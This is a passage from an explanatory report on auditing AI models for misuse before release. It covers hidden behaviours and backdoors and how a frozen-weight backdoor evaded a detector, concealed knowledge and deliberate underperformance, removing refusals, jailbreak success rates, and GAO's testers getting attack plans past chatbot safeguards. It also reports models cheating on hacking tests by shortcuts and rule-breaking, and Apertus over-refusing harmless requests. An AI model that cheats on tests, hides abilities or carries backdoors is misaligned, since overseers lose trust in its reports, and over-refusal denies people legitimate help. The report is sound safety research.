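| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
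| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper in the three best combinations is another language model that writes many varied prompts. *AuditBench* classifies these techniques as black-box because they use only a model's inputs and outputs, but they aren't available in an ordinary chat window. An auditor can therefore gain a lot from permission to prompt a model in unusual formats, even without seeing its activations.

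How much the internal tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The tools helped on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the auditor's success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Some tools helped in particular cases. With ordinary chat, the auditor found one model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. The best black-box tools reached 15.

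The researchers give several reasons why useful evidence often failed to help. The auditor ignored the raw text completion tool in two-thirds of the investigations where it was available. Steering towards honesty made models admit to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, which sent the auditor after false leads. In other cases the evidence was good but the auditor misread it, for example by reading a model's growing enthusiasm as sycophancy. Some of the gap may therefore narrow as auditing models improve. The experiment probably also makes the tools look more effective than they are, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, whereas a behaviour that arose gradually throughout training might be more diffuse.

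In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tried to get models to report their own hidden behaviour. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, giving each a known behaviour, then trained a single small set of extra weights, the adapter, that made every copy describe what it had learned. The auditor attaches the adapter to a new model with the same base and asks that model about its behaviour. On the *AuditBench* models, an auditor with this tool succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for raw text completion with a helper, so the adapter's lead may be as small as one point.

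Another test of the adapter was closer to misuse. An attacker can fine-tune a model through a developer's programming interface so that it answers harmful requests written in a cipher while still refusing the same requests in plain text. Because the training examples are either harmless or encrypted, the developer may not notice. Shenoy and colleagues built nine such models. The adapter exposed the missing refusals in seven of them at least once, with an average success rate of 57.8%, but it never revealed the cipher. On a reconstruction of the model from the 2025 auditing game, it brought out 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with two without it. The model had picked up one of the 16 without direct training. The adapter did not reveal the objective behind the behaviours.

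The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to falsely report similar ones. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about two models that were underperforming on purpose, and in 15.8% of its answers about *AuditBench* models that were not. This difference is useful across many answers, but a single answer is weak evidence.

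The results of automated audits can also depend on the background material the auditor receives. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested two auditor models against two target models on coding tasks, using Petri, in which a panel of other models scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. When the auditor received an outside codebase as inspiration for realistic scenarios, the scores for reward hacking, meaning cheating on impossible tasks, fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. When it received records of the target's earlier performance on a related test, the scores rose for all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase also appeared when the auditor received only the summary of the paper describing the test, so it had probably learned what to look for but little about the target.

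Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on harmful compliance, in which a coding agent carries out harmful instructions mixed in with ordinary ones. Harmful compliance is the behaviour closest to misuse, but the researchers had to leave one auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, out of that analysis because OpenAI's safeguards had blocked many of its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk. A low score in an automated audit can therefore reflect the auditor's instructions or safeguards as much as the target's behaviour, which makes the score hard to interpret on its own.

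In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues examined how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They reasoned that a model that already has the behaviour, but shows it only in rare circumstances, should need less training to show it everywhere. They fine-tuned models on open examples of the behaviour while allowing only a random fraction of the weights to change, then divided the resulting score by the same model's score when all the weights could change. A ratio near 1 means that changing a fraction of the weights brought out the behaviour almost as fully as changing all of them, which suggests that the model already had it.

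To test this, Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from clean ones, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished all five. The method also separated seven *AuditBench* models from the original, most clearly when 10–20% of the weights could change, even though the training examples only resembled the planted behaviours. It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. When 5% of the weights could change, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two others that the model was not known to have.

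An auditor has to suspect a behaviour before using this method, because it needs examples to train on. Adapters and automated auditors, by contrast, can suggest behaviours to check. The method still suits misuse audits fairly well, since auditors usually have a list of the harmful behaviours that worry them. It doesn't reveal what triggers a behaviour, and its false alarm and miss rates are unknown. Kane and colleagues also selected the seven *AuditBench* models partly for how clearly they showed their behaviour.

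### Concealed ability

A developer that wanted to avoid special safeguards could make a dangerous model look ignorant. *Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, March 2026) examined whether a model's answers to unrelated questions reveal that it is hiding knowledge. The researchers used fine-tuning or instructions in the prompt to make models conceal what they knew about harmless topics, such as athletes or wars, and then asked the models for short stories. They trained a classifier to tell the stories of concealing models from those of honest ones, using only the text and not the activations.

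The classifier recognised fine-tuned concealment 98% of the time on models and topics that were new to it, probably because the fine-tuning had made the models less fluent and more repetitive. It recognised concealment by instruction only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, concealment by instruction was harder to detect in larger models. On Llama 3 70B and on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier did no better than chance, even when trained on stories from the same model. Ten computer science students did somewhat better than chance on a small model, but often disagreed with one another.

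This finding suggests that in a black-box audit, an auditor cannot count on noticing from a large model's general style that its developer has given it hidden instructions. The experiment didn't test whether the auditor could draw out the hidden knowledge with clever questions. The result also doesn't show that larger models hide things of their own accord, because the researchers gave them the instructions.

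Ashok and colleagues recommend running the weights directly, which removes any hidden prompt, and they join calls for developers to publish weights for this purpose. For a misuse audit, publication has a serious drawback, since it would also let anyone strip out the safeguards. An auditor who can run the model on the developer's servers and choose the whole prompt gets the same benefit. Concealment built into the weights is a different problem. Brief fine-tuning is a better remedy for it than reading activations, as Taylor and colleagues show with the underperforming models they built.

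### Behaviour planted upstream

Many companies build products on models that somebody else trained. A developer, or a state that can give a developer orders, could plant a behaviour in the model before the company receives it. The behaviour might be a constant bias, like the preference for Russia in *AuditBench*, or a backdoor that responds only to a trigger. Anyone who knows the trigger can misuse the model later, and the company that released it may be one of the victims.

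*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how a backdoor works inside Gaperon-8B. During pretraining, the model's makers planted a harmless backdoor that makes it switch from English to French when it reads a Latin phrase of nine tokens (short pieces of text). The model assembles the phrase in the first 10–20% of its layers, then carries the signal in a part of its activations separate from the one that normally represents which language it is writing. A defender who searched the middle layers for signs of French would therefore miss the backdoor. Similarly, an auditor who probed for political content might find no sign of a political backdoor until the very end of the computation.

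Other researchers try to detect triggers without understanding the mechanism. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that several methods recognise simple triggers with AUROCs above 0.94 once the backdoor is firmly established. Methods that rely on activations do worse when the trigger depends on context, such as details in a user's biography. The tests measure whether a method can pick out triggered prompts from a mixture, which is again easier than finding an unknown trigger. *BackFlush* (2026) argues that most existing detectors assume a narrow kind of trigger and fail on misinformation, the payload one would expect in a propaganda campaign.

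Reading a model's weights directly avoids the need for a triggered prompt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistical test that picks out the most suspicious token in a fine-tuned model's vocabulary without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two small models, that token was part of the real trigger. The test found none of 16 backdoors when the attacker had prepared for it by freezing part of the model while planting the backdoor and then filling that part with other values. In the eight models filled with random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. Traces of the trigger remained in some of the weights, so a better test might find them, but a state with a serious interest in a backdoor would presumably prepare too.

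How often a model reports a planted behaviour also depends on when it was planted. When Shenoy and colleagues added a behaviour after building their adapter, the model reported it in 22–26% of answers, compared with 8–10% when the behaviour was already in the base model. An auditor who receives a finished model from a foreign developer faces the second, harder case, with no earlier copy known to be clean. Access to the training record would help, but the developer or state under suspicion controls it.

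### What an alarm is worth

All 56 *AuditBench* models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often auditors find a planted behaviour but not how often they would wrongly flag a clean model. False alarms matter a great deal if planted behaviour is rare. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 models, 20 of which have a planted behaviour, using a method that detects 80% of planted behaviours and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. These rates are invented but would be respectable. The auditors would flag 16 models with a planted behaviour and 49 clean ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged models would be clean.

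| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Clean | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are correct. The method is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance that a model has a planted behaviour from 2% to about 25%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.4%. But it would be wrong to accuse a developer or a government based on one alarm. Even with the rates reported for the deception probes (at least 95% detection and 1% false alarms), 19 or 20 alarms would be correct and about ten would be false.

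A second test of the 65 suspects would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would leave about 13 models with planted behaviours and two or three clean ones, although the auditors would have missed seven of the 20 planted behaviours in total. But the mistakes may well be related. For instance, two methods that both react to signs of recent fine-tuning would tend to raise false alarms about the same harmless models.

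## Measuring dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards

To find out how much a model would help a hacker, an auditor eventually has to test it on hacking tasks. The model's activations may show that it has an ability, but not how useful that ability would be to an attacker. Testing for misuse therefore relies mostly on behavioural evaluation, which has to measure both what the model can do without safeguards and how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

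### From a feared harm to a test

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) explains how to design such tests and sets out the reasoning behind them step by step. It is a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST published this second version in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. Digital Policy Alert's page tracking the draft, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists no later step. The office that wrote the draft, then the US AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

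Measurement starts with a threat profile, which NIST wants developers to write before they train the model. A profile names the people who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the tasks the model would help with, and the harm itself. One ability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a government would use automated discovery of software flaws differently, and they start with different skills and amounts of money.

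Next, the developer looks for the bottleneck, the step that currently limits the attacker. NIST distinguishes three ways in which a model could ease one in hacking. It could automate work, so that each attacker attempts more attacks. It could make each attempt more likely to succeed, or let people attack who couldn't before. NIST gives a simple calculation for automation. Suppose a task takes up 20% of the time in an operation and a model automates it completely. Each operation then takes 80% as long, so attackers can carry out 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm grows in proportion, then:

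*added risk = 1.25 × baseline − baseline = 0.25 × baseline*

By the same arithmetic, automating a task that takes up 2% of the time adds only about 2% to the harm, however well the model performs it, so the choice of task matters a great deal. NIST acknowledges that the real relationship is probably less simple, because each extra target may be harder to break into, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers. For rare disasters, it suggests multiplying the impact by how much the model increases the likelihood.

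The developer then builds a task that closely resembles the bottleneck. "Finding software flaws" is too vague, since NIST sees a large difference in difficulty and impact between common website flaws and flaws in operating systems or firewalls. The test should also reflect how the attacker would use the model, whether as an adviser to a person or as an agent working alone. Reliability matters too, but how much depends on the number of attempts the attacker gets. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five tries on a private copy of the target (1 − 0.7⁵), but only a 30% chance against a closely monitored target that allows one attempt.

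A test score leads to action only once somebody sets a threshold. Anthropic (2026) sets two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make known weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns the development of new ones. Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1, so it runs automated filters that try to detect and block requests for this kind of help.

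NIST proposes no risk thresholds and leaves developers to set them according to their own tolerance for risk. Commenters objected, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) listed risk thresholds first among its five requested changes. A developer that sets its own threshold can also move it, so an auditor needs to know whether the developer set it before seeing the results.

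The last step is to compare a model's risk with that of existing models and tools. NIST wants developers to estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what attackers can already do. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the total risk can grow large even though each slightly stronger model adds little to the one before it.

Developers also compare models with one another to reduce testing. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 fell short of CB-2 because the stronger Opus 5.5 did. It used similar reasoning for the small Haiku 5.5, running only automated tests of its abilities in this field. Yet Haiku did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting properties of RNA sequences, which was one part of one test. Anthropic found that Haiku struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so the conclusion probably holds. But a model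 that is weaker overall can be stronger at one step, and that step could be the bottleneck.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. It matters most when a test result is meant to reassure, because a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

Much of the work goes into the scaffold, the software around the model that lets it run commands, read the results, keep notes and try again. NIST recommends that testers prepare two sets of similar tasks. On the development set, they try out prompts and scaffolds, read the records of failed attempts and fix problems, such as the model repeatedly calling a debugger that isn't installed. They then run the best version on the test set, which they haven't used for tuning. Otherwise, they might end up with a scaffold that suits only the tasks they have already seen.

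A model's score also depends on how much computing the testers pay for. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the British AI Security Institute's list of its publications, raising the cap on computing changes a model's measured ability and how fast the field appears to be advancing. More computing lets a model reason for longer or make more attempts. Hackers can often check easily whether an attempt has worked, so they can run many and keep the one that succeeds. A well-funded state could probably outspend most testers. NIST advises testers to allow for such a gap when they interpret results.

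A test of the model alone can therefore understate what it will do inside a larger system. The problem gets worse after release, when attackers and security researchers build their own scaffolds. NIST says testers cannot recreate this work in the time they have. It suggests that developers estimate the likely gains and add them to the measured ability, with a larger allowance for unfamiliar kinds of model. Nobody yet has a good method for calculating the allowance.

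The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society, two American non-profits, argued in comments on NIST's first draft that risk assessments of a model on its own often fail to predict the risks of products built on it. A test may measure something irrelevant to the product, and companies that adapt a model can bypass its safeguards, sometimes without meaning to. An auditor can reduce this problem by testing the model with the tools and instructions that will accompany it at release, but can't test the products that other people will build later.

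### Removing the refusals

In a test score, refusal can look the same as inability. Suppose one model can complete only 10% of a set of hacking tasks but never refuses, and another can complete all of them but refuses 90%. Both score 10%. If somebody finds a way around the refusals, the first model still scores 10% and the second scores 100%. To separate ability from refusal, testers measure ability on a version of the model with reduced safeguards and test the safeguards separately.

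Refusal rates are a poor guide to ability. Anthropic gave its models 61 harmful hacking requests, ten times each, without the extra safeguards it adds to its products. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the time and Opus 5.5 81.0%, although Opus is a much stronger model. The rates are almost the same, so they don't show how much more a malicious user could get out of Opus after getting past its refusals.

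Developers of closed models can give outsiders a version that does not refuse requests. In 2025, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute test models without guardrails, along with prototypes of its safeguards and internal policy documents, for work on preventing biological misuse. Such models need careful containment. For example, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that an incident the institute disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened during tests with the misuse filters off and internet access on.

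The case for this kind of testing is strongest for open-weight models, whose users can remove the refusals themselves. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents one example, a family of models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre. The October 2026 release has versions with 8 and 70 billion weights, and the developers also published the training data and code. They evaluated the models' dangerous abilities independently of the refusals.

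For every release candidate, the team made an "abliterated" version, which lacks the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. They tested both versions in five languages, including Serbian as a less common one. They also gave the abliterated models to outside evaluators, including a security company, a defence research centre and a federal laboratory specialising in chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The safety lead then recommended whether to release the model, and a single serious risk could have blocked the release.

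| Feared misuse | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Making chemical, radiological or explosive weapons at home | Realistic-looking recipes, but too little information for assembly and nothing beyond what is on the web |
| Military and other dual-use knowledge | Nothing useful in the cases they tried |
| Hacking | Limited usefulness, well below that of other common open-weight models |
| Propaganda in less common languages | No texts that got past common free detectors of AI writing |
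| Help with sexual abuse | No more compliance than from other abliterated models of the same size |

These results support the decision to release, though some more strongly than others. Xu and colleagues left biological and nuclear weapons out of the first scenario because a person at home would lack the equipment. That is sensible for a medium-sized model, but it wouldn't be if the user were a state. In the hacking test, the model did worse partly because it didn't reliably produce output in the format that automated tools need. A determined user might be able to fix that with some fine-tuning, so removing refusals doesn't fully elicit the model's abilities. The propaganda test measured whether free detectors flagged the text, but an operator would care more about whether readers believed it.

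Apertus's refusals were fairly weak. Xu and colleagues report that the 8-billion-weight model complied with 1.3% of plainly worded harmful requests, but with 31.5% when testers used known jailbreaks. They write that the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited ability, which users can't switch off. Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning, because the team withheld its manual test criteria to avoid helping malicious users. It offers the review report on request.

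### Hacking tasks and simulated networks

Hacking is easier to test than most kinds of misuse because the target can be a real computer system that nobody depends on. In the most common format, capture the flag, testers set up a vulnerable system and hide a short string of text, the flag, where the model can reach it only by exploiting a weakness. The model passes if it submits the flag before reaching a limit on messages or computing, so a program can grade the test. Social engineering, the manipulation of people, has no equally mature automated tests because the outcome depends on how a person reacts.

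NIST warns against reading these scores as direct measures of real-world hacking, because the tasks are small and guaranteed to have a solution. Comparing a model with other models or with human experts is safer. A new model that scores worse than publicly available ones probably won't be much better than they are at finding real flaws, and a model that can't solve tasks that take experts an hour is unlikely to manage work that takes them weeks. The solutions may also be in the training data, since competitors often publish their methods, so NIST suggests keeping some tasks private.

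Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Mythos Preview scored 68.6% in a slightly later comparison by the institute.

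| Model | Average pass rate on expert tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

A three-point gap between the top two models means little when the same model's score differs by four points between reports. The lead of nearly 20 points over the previous generation is much harder to attribute to chance.

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion combines many in sequence. Testers therefore also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several machines. The AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while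 Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, which simulates an industrial control system. Because it got stuck in the office network that leads to the controls, the AI Security Institute doesn't conclude that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score.

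The ranges are easier than real targets in important ways, since no defenders are watching and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had been given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Models also cheat on these tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic took shortcuts or broke explicit rules in the institute's hacking tests, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Solving a task by a shortcut is weak evidence of the skill the task was meant to test. But a real attacker has no rules to follow, so an auditor should read the records of these runs before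 discarding them. Some shortcuts exploit the test itself and would be useless elsewhere, while others may be a kind of hacking.

### When the tests become too easy

Some tests stop being informative within months. The AI Security Institute also measures a model's time horizon, the length of the longest task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long human experts need for the task. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. This raised the implied yearly growth from a little under threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too, and with success rates close to 100%, their abilities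 began to exceed what the tests could measure. A newer version of Mythos later cleared all the institute's attack simulations, according to the headline of The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

A saturated test shows that a model can do everything in it, but not how much more the model can do. Two models that score 98% and 99% might be almost equal or far apart on harder tasks. The test also can't show whether progress is speeding up, since no score can rise above 100%. The AI Security Institute predicted that ranges without defences would become saturated, and it plans ranges with active monitoring and staff who respond to incidents. NIST suggests a cheaper way to make a saturated test somewhat harder, which is to give the model less information about the flaw it has to exploit.

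Once a model passes every available test of dangerous abilities, its developer can no longer use the simplest argument for releasing it, that its scores are too low for it to do serious harm. The case for release then has to rest on safeguards, restricted access, or the claim that attackers already have something as good.

The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An ability that a closed model has today may therefore appear within a year in an open-weight model without working safeguards. A developer's restrictions thus become less useful over time, though defenders can use the months in between to fix flaws.

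### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard test starts with a goal that a red team should not be able to reach. The team usually works on a harmless substitute to avoid producing a real weapon. NIST stresses that the substitute must be at least as easy to achieve as the real harm. If the team fails at something harder, that is not evidence that an attacker would fail at the real harm.

The team should also be a fair stand-in for the attacker. NIST recommends testers who have the relevant expertise, are independent of the developer and have no reason to want the safeguards to look good. If they have less time or money than an attacker would, the developer can compensate by giving them extra access or splitting the goal into smaller parts. The testers then work out the least access they need to reach the goal. For a closed model, a goal that requires access to the weights is less worrying than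 one that requires only a chat window.

A red team testing an open-weight model needs permission to fine-tune it, because users will be able to do the same. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and left other abilities largely unaffected, but its effects didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning.

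Good safeguards also have to let harmless requests through. Alongside harmful hacking requests, Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 on 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and the model helped with 98.9% of them. Apertus did worse on a set of requests meant to look dangerous but be harmless. Xu and colleagues found that the smaller Apertus model's refusal rate on this set rose from 3.6% to 81.5% over the later stages of training, though some of the requests deserved refusal. A developer that tested only harmful requests would count such a change as an improvement.

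This balance is especially difficult to strike with hacking, because a thief and a careful programmer can both ask a model to find the flaws in code. NIST doubts that developers can block every such request from the thief without blocking the programmer, and recommends combining refusals with other measures, such as watching how an account behaves over time. A test made up of openly malicious requests therefore covers only the easy cases, and a high refusal rate on it is little evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who sounds like an engineer.

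An auditor learns less from a red team's failure than it may seem. If a team makes 300 attempts and none works, a common rule of thumb says the true success rate could still be as high as 3 / 300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This calculation may understate the risk, because it assumes that attackers use the same methods as the testers. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so safeguards that passed before then were tested only against older methods.

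A pass is therefore most useful when it is reported with the effort testers made to break the safeguards. Readers can roughly judge which attackers the safeguards would stop if they know that five specialists with full knowledge of the filters failed for six weeks, but not if they know only that the model passed red-teaming. To make that judgment, they need to know each team's expertise, resources, access and time, which NIST asks developers to record.

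In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested the four most-used chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. With the help of experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned each chatbot to one of them. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, published that October, reports that all four produced information that could be used for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable. The companies generally said that they would keep improving the safety of their products.

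GAO tested each chatbot on only one scenario, so the results don't rank them. The study also didn't measure how much the chatbots added to what the same investigators could have found without them, so it doesn't establish the marginal risk. In every case, the safeguards reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but GAO still got its plans. An auditor who checked only whether the safeguards reacted would have passed all four products, so an audit has to measure whether the user got what they wanted.

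## The argument that an audit can catch misuse before release

GAO's investigators got their attack plans from chatbots that the public was already using. The case for auditing a model earlier, and with more access, is that somebody could find such weaknesses before an attacker does. It has four premises:

1. Whatever makes a misuse possible is already in the model or its release setup before release.
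2. An auditor can detect it.
3. What the auditor finds in testing holds in real use.
4. Somebody with the power to change or stop the release acts on the finding.

An audit prevents a given misuse only if all four premises hold for it, so modest doubts about each premise compound. If each premise held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones held (an invented figure), audits would prevent 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of misuse.

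The premises concern kinds of misuse, such as writing exploits, not particular campaigns. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) ask three questions about a system and a harmful task: whether the system can do the task even once, how well it does it compared with other tools, and whether anybody uses it that way. Testers can study the first two before release, but actual use depends on the skills, resources and intentions of people they will probably never meet, and experts often guess wrong about such people. In the 1980s, American analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police.

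### The danger exists before release

The argument assumes that what an audit needs to examine exists before release, and this seems true for hacking. A model that can find software flaws has that ability when training ends, and the developer has usually designed the filters and access rules by release.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most misuse isn't like this. A phishing email tricks the reader into opening a malicious link, but its text is ordinary. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model isn't given. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They make the same point about disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased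 vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false ones did.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against audits of the model alone. They accept that some material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, is harmful whoever asks for it, and Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings. A structural audit covers the product too. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to spot a malicious account afterwards than to make a model refuse correctly, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests together. Before release, an auditor can check whether the developer will keep records of those requests and connect them.

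*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a stricter remedy: giving sensitive answers only to verified users. This should stop many criminals, but it would probably do less against a government, which can supply an employee with a real company and a plausible job.

Adam Hadley, who directs the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, describes in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) a pilot that graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. When only the stated purpose of a request changed, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the model can't distinguish liars from honest users. But an auditor can measure this weakness before release, and the developer can respond by making the model rely less on the user's word.

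Marginal risk matters most here. If every available model writes persuasive emails, an audit will find that ability each time and give the developer no reason to treat this model differently. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want red teams to assume that people can misuse any model, and to look for new abilities, such as automating a whole cyberattack, so that defenders get a warning. Such an audit can be useful even if it doesn't change the release.

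### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a model before release can use any dangerous abilities it already has. A state that wanted a model without filters or account checks could try to steal the weights instead of signing up as a customer. METR points out that a developer can end abuse through its API by withdrawing the model, but can't remove the risk of theft by stopping work on it. That risk lasts as long as the weights exist and somebody might reach them. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before their own staff use a model widely, and to secure the weights they have before they train stronger models.

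Theft of a model's weights can also invalidate an audit that was accurate when it was finished. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains how testers might justify claiming that they have drawn out as much ability as an attacker could. The testers can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored interface. Someone who steals the weights can do everything the testers did, without a time limit. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that protecting the weights is critical whenever a safety argument depends on access that only evaluators have. An auditor of a closed model should therefore either examine how the developer stores the weights or state that the conclusions assume nobody steals them.

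### An auditor can detect it

Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions behind any claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability:

- The testers have thought of every way to cause the harm that an attacker could find.
- Their test tasks are good stand-ins for the real ones.
- They have drawn out the model's full ability.

A test task is a good stand-in for a real task if success at the real task requires success at the test. A model that fails the test must then also fail at the real task. This inference does not hold if there is another route to the harm. For example, a model might fail every test of writing new exploits and still help an intruder a great deal by sorting through thousands of stolen files.

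Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, because testers only have to match human attackers. They expect this to be harder when the attacker is a state. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* likewise predicts that evaluators will outperform amateurs but not necessarily well-funded groups, which may invest heavily if a model offers them something new. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model can't help hackers, calls for more thorough elicitation when the attackers of concern are more sophisticated.

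A finding that a model gives "no significant help" is incomplete unless it specifies whom the model doesn't help. NIST's threat profiles already describe the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, divides that description into six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A novice with a free weekend and a military unit with two years differ on all six. Zhang wants developers to set the profile before they test, much as medical researchers register their plans in advance so that they can't adjust them to suit the results.

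Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company released the model anyway, and warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out the next level of ability with current methods.

Testers also miss kinds of misuse they don't test for. In the *CTC Sentinel* pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. A tester who asked only about explosives would have thought the safeguards fairly good. The pilot itself covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on Tech Against Terrorism's list.

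These difficulties weaken claims that a danger is absent much more than claims that it is present, so the premise is fairly strong for dangers that an auditor looks for and finds, but weak as a basis for declaring a model safe.

### Models that recognise a test

A test of safeguards assumes that the model treats the tester like any other user. This assumption may be wrong if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

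In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this recognition in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion weights. As in the sleeper-agent experiment, they built a probe from pairs of prompts. The 16 pairs differed only in whether the prompt described a real user or an AI evaluator. They then tested whether the probe could tell real chatbot conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. Its AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model.

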